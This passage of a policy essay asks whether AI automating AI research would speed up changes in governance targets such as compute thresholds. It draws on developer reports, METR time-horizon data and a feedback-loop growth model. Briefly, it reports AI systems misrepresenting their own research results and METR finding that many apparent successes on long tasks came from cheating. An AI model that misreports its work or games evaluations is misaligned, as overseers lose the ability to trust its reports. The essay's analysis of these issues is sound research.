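# Whether AI-automated research would make slow-moving governance targets change fast

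## Slow-moving targets and the case that they would speed up

International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) take years to negotiate, while AI companies release stronger systems every few months. One answer is to base the rules on features of AI development that change slowly, such as the computing power that goes into the strongest models. It is unclear whether those features would still change slowly if AI systems took over AI research.

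### Some basic terms

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Algorithms, in this context, are the methods used to build and train the model, including the choice of architecture and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and these open-weight models stay in circulation even if the developer later regrets the release.

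Training and inference both need compute, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Engineers measure a model's training compute by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that American rules have singled out, would take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks.

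The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates this saving at roughly threefold a year. Gains from better algorithms, data and training methods on the same chips are called software progress.

### The pacing objection and the reply to it

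People who work on AI rules often complain that the rules lag behind the technology. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Chinese and foreign experts contrast multilateral negotiations, which typically run for years, with an AI industry that renews its products monthly or even weekly. National law is slow too. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors note that major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, whereas the best systems improve markedly from month to month. A participant quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU), called the "pacing problem" probably the greatest challenge on the governance side.

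From this observation, the pacing objection concludes that international AI rules will always lag too far behind the technology to work. The experts at the World Internet Conference stopped short of that conclusion and asked for more agile institutions, beginning with shared technology tracking and early warning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and other sources use "pacing" in an unrelated sense, to mean deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances. "Deliberate slowdown" is a clearer name for that policy.

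A rule that applied to AI companies would not need rewriting at every model release, as a rule that named particular models would. Financial regulators supervise banks and insurers as firms, whatever products they sell next. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend the same approach for AI because risky products change quickly in those industries too. They propose duties for any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set amount. They wrote with American statutes in mind, but a treaty could take the same approach, and its text would stay the same as models changed.

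A governance target is a feature that a rule attaches to. Three matter most here. The first is training compute, which lawmakers already use most directly, by setting thresholds above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties. The second is the set of frontier developers, the companies or state programmes able to build models at or near the highest current capability. The third is the risk profile of AI, meaning which harms the technology makes possible and who could cause them. A single bill can use all three. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have picked out models by training compute, placed duties on their developers, and aimed those duties at "critical harms", certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

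Choosing a slow-moving target helps with the speed of AI research but offers little protection against a breakthrough that makes the target irrelevant. The World Internet Conference experts list the direction of research as a difficulty separate from its speed, since nobody foresaw when or by which route the important breakthroughs would come.

### The counter-argument

Against the reply stands an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

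1. The targets are steady because human research is slow.
2. AI systems will automate that research.
3. Automation will compress years of AI progress into months.
4. The targets depend on software progress.
5. So the targets will shift within months.

If the conclusion is right, negotiators who chose a slow target to escape the pacing objection would face it again, because the target would now move as fast as the models once did. Some of the best-known work on compute thresholds relies on the opposite expectation. Heim and Koessler accept that more efficient algorithms weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk, but they suppose that the change "might occur gradually rather than abruptly", which would leave regulators time to adjust. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who already doubt that training compute is a good proxy for danger, warn that it could become a worse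 one if automated research finds architectures that need far less of it.

The argument needs premise 1, even though the conclusion seems to follow from the other three, because a target can depend on software progress and still change slowly if something else limits how fast it changes. Suppose a developer needs both a new training method and a new data centre before it can build its next model. If an AI system invents the method in a week, the developer may still have to wait years for the data centre. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show, for each target, that research has been limiting how fast it changes.

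The self-accelerating loop in premises 2 and 3 is a much older idea than any AI law. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good finished revising the paper in May 1964, according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, though sources date it anywhere from 1964 to 1966. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky later used Good's argument to ask how fast intelligence would grow if it were reinvested in producing more intelligence. By July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held the workshop described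 in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), leading companies were already using their best models to help build the next ones. The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues brought the idea to policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose twenty-two authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and judge from preliminary evidence that it could happen.

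The 2026 version of the argument assumes less than Good's, since it does not require a single machine that outdoes every human at everything. Chan and colleagues describe a workforce made up of a very large number of copies of AI systems that do research as well as experts, and whose improvements go into the next generation of the same workforce. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips have to wait for manufacturing and construction that usually take years. How much of the work AI systems do today is a question of measurement, but one figure in the paper gives an idea of the speed. Anthropic reports that in March 2026 AI did 1% of its research work with people supervising only in broad terms, and that by August the share had reached 26%.

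Such an acceleration would be a problem for governance because technology would speed up more than the institutions that govern it. Forethought illustrates this with a thought experiment in which all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 still happens over that century, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Diplomats, legislators and courts would be in that position. At a tenfold speed-up, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would open for signature after thirty years' worth of progress at the old rate.

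### What holds each target steady

Premise 1 is that all the targets are steady for one reason, the pace of human research. Capital, chip supply, law and habit are the rival explanations, and their importance varies from target to target.

Training compute doubles about every six months, but it is a usable target because its growth has been regular and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace compute trends to the economics of hardware and treat investment as an informed bet by people risking their own money. Human research speed has little effect on either. A laboratory with a new method can still train only on the chips it has or can rent. Premise 1 therefore looks wrong for the size of the largest training runs, and faster research would not by itself multiply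 the supply of chips.

Regulators, however, count operations because models above the threshold tend to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than models below it. That relation does depend on algorithms, so premise 1 is much more plausible here. If researchers find efficiency improvements three times a year instead of once, the threshold will become a poor guide to capability sooner.

Even so, human research can also change governance targets quickly. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better the more inference compute it used. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that its smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and most other frontier developers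 soon copied the approach. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the laws that the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were preparing at the time were largely based on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, the long first stage of training. Human researchers undermined that assumption within months, without automated researchers. This counts against premise 1, that human research is slow, but somewhat supports the worry behind the conclusion.

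A threshold set in law also stays the same until someone changes it, so it can look stable long after the models it covers have changed. The procedures for updating thresholds differ. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission may amend the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

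The set of frontier developers changes slowly mainly because entry is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A newcomer needs capital, chips, buildings and staff, and a clever algorithm does not directly provide any of these. Premise 1 seems weakest for this target. Existing rules also rely on business facts, with California and New York using revenue together with computing power to identify large developers, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

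Faster research would affect this target in opposing ways. Heim and Koessler expect less wealthy developers to cross any fixed compute threshold as algorithms become more efficient and chips cheaper, and an open-weight release gives a finished model to people who could never have paid to train one. On the other hand, a company that automated its research first might pull ahead of its rivals. Toner and colleagues expect that, if research accelerates, the gap will widen between the systems the public can use and those inside the companies. Because "frontier" is a relative term, a hundred firms might reach last year's best performance while the same half-dozen stayed in front. A rule that covered only the leaders would then still apply to the same half-dozen firms and not to the hundred.

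The risk profile depends partly on research, which affects whether a model can help someone break into a power grid or design a pathogen. But Heim and Koessler name two other influences on how dangerous a given model is: the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and society's ability to withstand attacks, failures and emergencies. Those change with politics, policing, public health and institutional habits. Some harms also require people to rely heavily on AI before its failure can hurt them, and that reliance spreads as fast as firms and governments adopt AI.

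Premise 1 may therefore hold for one kind of harm and fail for another. In cyber attacks nearly everything is digital, and Chan and colleagues think that threats and defences could both move at the speed of AI systems. In biology the slow steps are mostly on the side of the defence, because a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas a vaccine needs factories, distribution and an injection for each recipient. Preparing a biological attack may also be slow, since advances in biology may have to rely on slower and costlier feedback from the physical world. How fast the risk profile would shift depends on which harm is at issue and which of these steps faster research could shorten.

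## How much of AI research is automated

Premise 2 of the counter-argument is that AI systems will automate AI research. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and run many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the problems. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

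### What AI systems do at each step

In a typical AI research project, researchers come up with an idea, turn it into an experiment, write and run the code, analyse the results and decide what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) covers what AI could do at roughly each of these steps.

AI systems can already help choose between research ideas. In an early experiment that the March paper cites, language models predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, and sometimes beat human experts. An automated pipeline has also produced ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though Chan and colleagues note in their September paper that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

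The best evidence on experiment design comes from a test that Anthropic ran in April 2026 and describes in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from what the weak supervisor could do alone to what the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

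Coding is the most automated step in AI research. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic tests how well its models can run experiments by giving each new model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. Large runs are also harder to manage, because engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene on the spot. According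 to the March paper, there is little data on how well AI systems help with this.

There is less evidence about analysis. AI systems draw charts and find patterns across many runs, but they sometimes misrepresent their own work, so a person still has to decide which results to trust. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, according to the September paper.

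Humans still mostly choose the direction of research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers took a detour during working sessions. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Neither set covers the choice of which problems a team should work on.

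### What the developers report

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because it includes only lines that can be traced to Claude, the tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools rather than people. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Both figures count trivial and crucial lines equally. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

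In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which grades research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, an independent research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic graded its work from Slack messages and other internal records. The 26% it reported for August is the share of work that Claude led. By then more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic notes that its own Claude models made the ratings.

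In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the intern and still set the research priorities. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours involved human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

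These companies choose what to publish, and the March paper warns that developers will probably share strong results for marketing and recruiting and may omit weak ones. Anthropic at least defines its measures, and they move in the same direction as those other developers report. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and to varying degrees in technical design and research ideas.

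### What outsiders have found

AI agents do less well in independent tests that ask for finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two case studies are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. But the results are consistent with Anthropic's own account that models carry out experiments well but have trouble judging what is worth finding out.

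In a later test in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two of them led its index of benchmark scores. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. Both his interpretation and the Epoch test suggest that benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's usefulness in actual research, but neither shows that this usefulness has stopped increasing.

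### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the outside measure that forecasters use most. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

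The 50% horizon grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs better than even odds, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's early 2026 figures for the best public models as about 12 hours at 50% and about an hour and a half at 80%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them is not closing.

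METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the best models, because they succeed at most of its longest tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model to estimate it. Without them, the fitted curve extends beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. The estimate of 12 hours already had a range of 5 to 61 hours. When METR tested Mythos Preview in the spring, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate.

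Another difficulty is that cheating can inflate scores on the longest tasks. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters even more for forecasts. Anthropic says the horizon doubles about every four months, while the September paper uses a doubling time of about three months since 2024. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 64 and the second by 256.

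### Why the share of work is not the gain in speed

Toner and colleagues define the automation of AI research as any use of AI that speeds up progress in that research. Chan and colleagues, in their March paper, count any use of AI to do parts of the work, whether or not it speeds up progress. The difference matters because a company could hand most of its work to AI and still not get a better model much sooner.

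If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 26 of them instantly, the other 74 remain, so the project goes only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 of the hours instantly, the project would go five times as fast, and better AI could not speed it up further without taking over some of the remaining 20. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces it, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

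AI also adds work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic did not save that time, because no one would have spent four years on the fixes. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument about code. Its author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

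The March paper proposes fourteen metrics because no single one captures automation or its effects. Some show how far AI has replaced people, such as the share of research spending that goes on compute, or the list of actions that AI systems may take without approval. Others come closer to measuring the speed of research, such as how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed score. A large and lasting improvement there would suggest that research had sped up. A third kind tracks how researchers spend their time. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether engineers who have stopped writing code now run more experiments or mostly check the AI's code.

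Anthropic has disclosed that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and that the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If agents are idle most of the time, their number could grow a lot without making research much faster.

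Staff estimates of their own speed are a poor measure of how much research is automated. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, informal Slack polls put the gain at around twelvefold for the best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

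Even accurate answers would have to be converted into an effect on overall progress, and experts disagree about the conversion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double the pace of AI progress. It interprets the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about an eightfold speedup. Anthropic has argued that doubling progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes, which the paper finds very hard to believe.

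### How much faster Anthropic has become

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

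Three months later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they thought 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also quite possible. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

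METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that it had not yet reached a twofold speedup.

The estimate may be too high. METR notes that the index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier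 scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Readers cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by writing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster too (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A doubling at one company is far short of the compression of years into months that premise 3 requires, but it does show that AI can speed up research considerably while still working mainly as an assistant, which is how METR describes its role at Anthropic.

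### When research might be fully automated

The shortest forecasts extend the recent trend. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In their September paper, Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons and estimate that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative, and a system that can finish a months-long project may still need someone to choose it.

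Other forecasts are slower. A METR model's median date for automating 99% of AI research tasks is 2032, according to the newsletter Natural 20, which reported the figure after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Those dates are for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100. AI research could be automated long before that, because the work is digital and the results are often easy to measure.

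Much of the disagreement is about judgment, meaning the ability to pick the right problem. Anthropic concedes that this ability may not come from more compute and data, in which case developers would need a new idea, such as a successor to the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models. But it argues that such ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If that is right, research could become much faster while people still choose its direction. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, saying it overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. Governance targets could therefore begin to shift well before any of the dates for full automation.

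## How automated researchers could accelerate progress

Premise 3, that automation will compress years of AI progress into months, requires more than a faster research staff. If AI doubles the speed of a company's researchers and they get no faster after that, each year's worth of progress takes six months. People who expect much greater compression think research would keep speeding up, because each improvement in AI would add to the labour that produces the next one.

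### The software feedback loop

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper divides the loop into two steps. First, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, because a developer can run more copies, the copies work faster, or they can do tasks that used to need a person. The larger workforce then finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which the developer uses to build better AI systems. The steps repeat on the same chips.

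Feedback of this kind is common and usually undramatic. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI systems are taking over a growing share of the work, so each advance speeds up more of the work behind the next one. Chip production is another possible loop, and Forethought has estimated about an 80% chance that it could sustain accelerating progress by itself. That loop would be much slower, so the claim about months depends mainly on software.

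The software loop has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simplified example in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues but slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

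Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. New ideas become harder to find in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time, so the loop speeds up as long as the number of papers needed less than doubles. In this version, the software would become infinitely good after eight months. That is impossible, so this arithmetic can describe only the early part of an explosion.

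### A workforce of millions

Chan and colleagues estimate the starting workforce of automated researchers by dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one developer's chips can generate in a day by the number needed for one researcher's working day. They estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. For the working day, they use about 500,000 tokens, the amount models generated in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens per working day could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end would enlarge the workforce several hundredfold or more.

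This range covers only the uncertainty about tokens. The estimate also assumes that a developer would use all its inference compute for research, although customers use much of it today, and that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more compute than current models. Eth and Davidson point out that the earliest systems able to automate all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

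Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to lower the cost of running automated researchers soon after they are developed. Chan and colleagues calculate that, even at the current pace of those gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

### When the loop accelerates

To work out whether such a workforce would keep speeding up, Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to innovation:

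dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- E is the effective amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the pace. If it is below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other.
- β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

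Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, meaning its percentage improvement per unit of time:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

Software progress speeds up with more research labour (E) but slows as the software (A) improves, because the easy ideas have gone. While humans do the research, E depends on how many people a company can hire. Under full automation it depends on the software itself, so Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant. This is straightforward if A measures how efficiently a model runs, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, better software produces smarter researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that each gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which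 they call potentially questionable.

Replacing E with kA gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The factor k^λ is constant, so the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as the software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

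In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Progress is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. They round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

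The same equation gives a fading loop when λ is lower. If λ is 0.71 and β stays at 1.01, r is about 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months elapsed if r is about 1.4 | Months elapsed if r is about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 10.5 | 17 |
| 6th | 15 | 48 |
| 9th | 17 | 107 |

After 17 months, the accelerating loop has improved the software about 500-fold and the fading loop eightfold. At a constant pace, a 500-fold improvement, or about nine doublings, would take about 40 months.

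The 17-month figure depends on more than r. A first doubling of 4.5 months means software initially improves about sixfold a year. Eth and Davidson estimate a doubling about every six months, or fourfold a year, which would delay the tenfold pace to about 23 months. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but almost double the time, from 17 months to about 32, because the acceleration depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by more than two and a half, even though Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to get in each other's way.

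### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r while humans still do the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. In the equation above, software improves at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, and r is then the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If software quality doubles twice in the time research effort doubles once, r is 2.

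Eth and Davidson rely on estimates by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to measure effort. For image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled about every nine months, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, it was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints), 1.6 for reducing the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider these estimates less relevant to frontier AI than the one for image recognition.

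Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied a similar method to image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, are 0.7 to 2.1 for image recognition, 0.4 to 2.7 for trial-and-error learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying values of λ and β for their worked example.

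Most of the central estimates are above 1, so an accelerating loop is a serious possibility. But the estimates agree partly because they share a method, so a flaw in it would affect them all.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

The estimates may be flawed because compute grew rapidly over the same years as software improved. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the extra chips. The transformer architecture, for instance, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing or grew slowly, r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

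Tom Cunningham and colleagues try to account for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by measuring research effort as an average of the growth in human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute used for research, weighted by companies' spending on each. This choice makes a large difference to r. They cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If software efficiency grew threefold a year, counting only staff gives an r between 1.0 and 1.6. If effort including compute grew fourfold a year, as the largest training runs have, r would be about 0.8. The returns to labour alone, the only input that grows in a software-driven explosion, would be lower still.

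The measure of software quality matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting gains across the whole process of building and running AI. With the same staff figures, r would be between 2.1 and 3.3. Existing estimates for AI mostly measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently they run them. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the returns are similar for training and running, and that a proper estimate would have to combine the two.

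Counting authors can bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field. Language models also benefit from ideas developed for image recognition, and a count limited to language research leaves out the researchers who developed them. A wider count would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language models. If the number of omitted researchers grew faster than the number counted, labour grew faster than estimated and r is too high. If it grew more slowly, r is too low.

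Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates focus on pretraining and leave out later improvements, such as additional training or better tools around the finished model. They also treat smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers. A very large number of mediocre researchers might never make a discovery that one genius could, in which case improvements in capability would add more to research than the equation allows.

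Even a perfect estimate of past r might not apply to an automated workforce. Economists have tested equations like this one mostly on research efforts that grew by a few percent a year. With λ at 1.40, an increase from 4,000 researchers to 20 million would immediately make progress about 150,000 times as fast, which nobody expects. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their example at today's pace. They also note that even a very large workforce has to solve some problems in sequence, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

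### One-off speed-up or runaway loop

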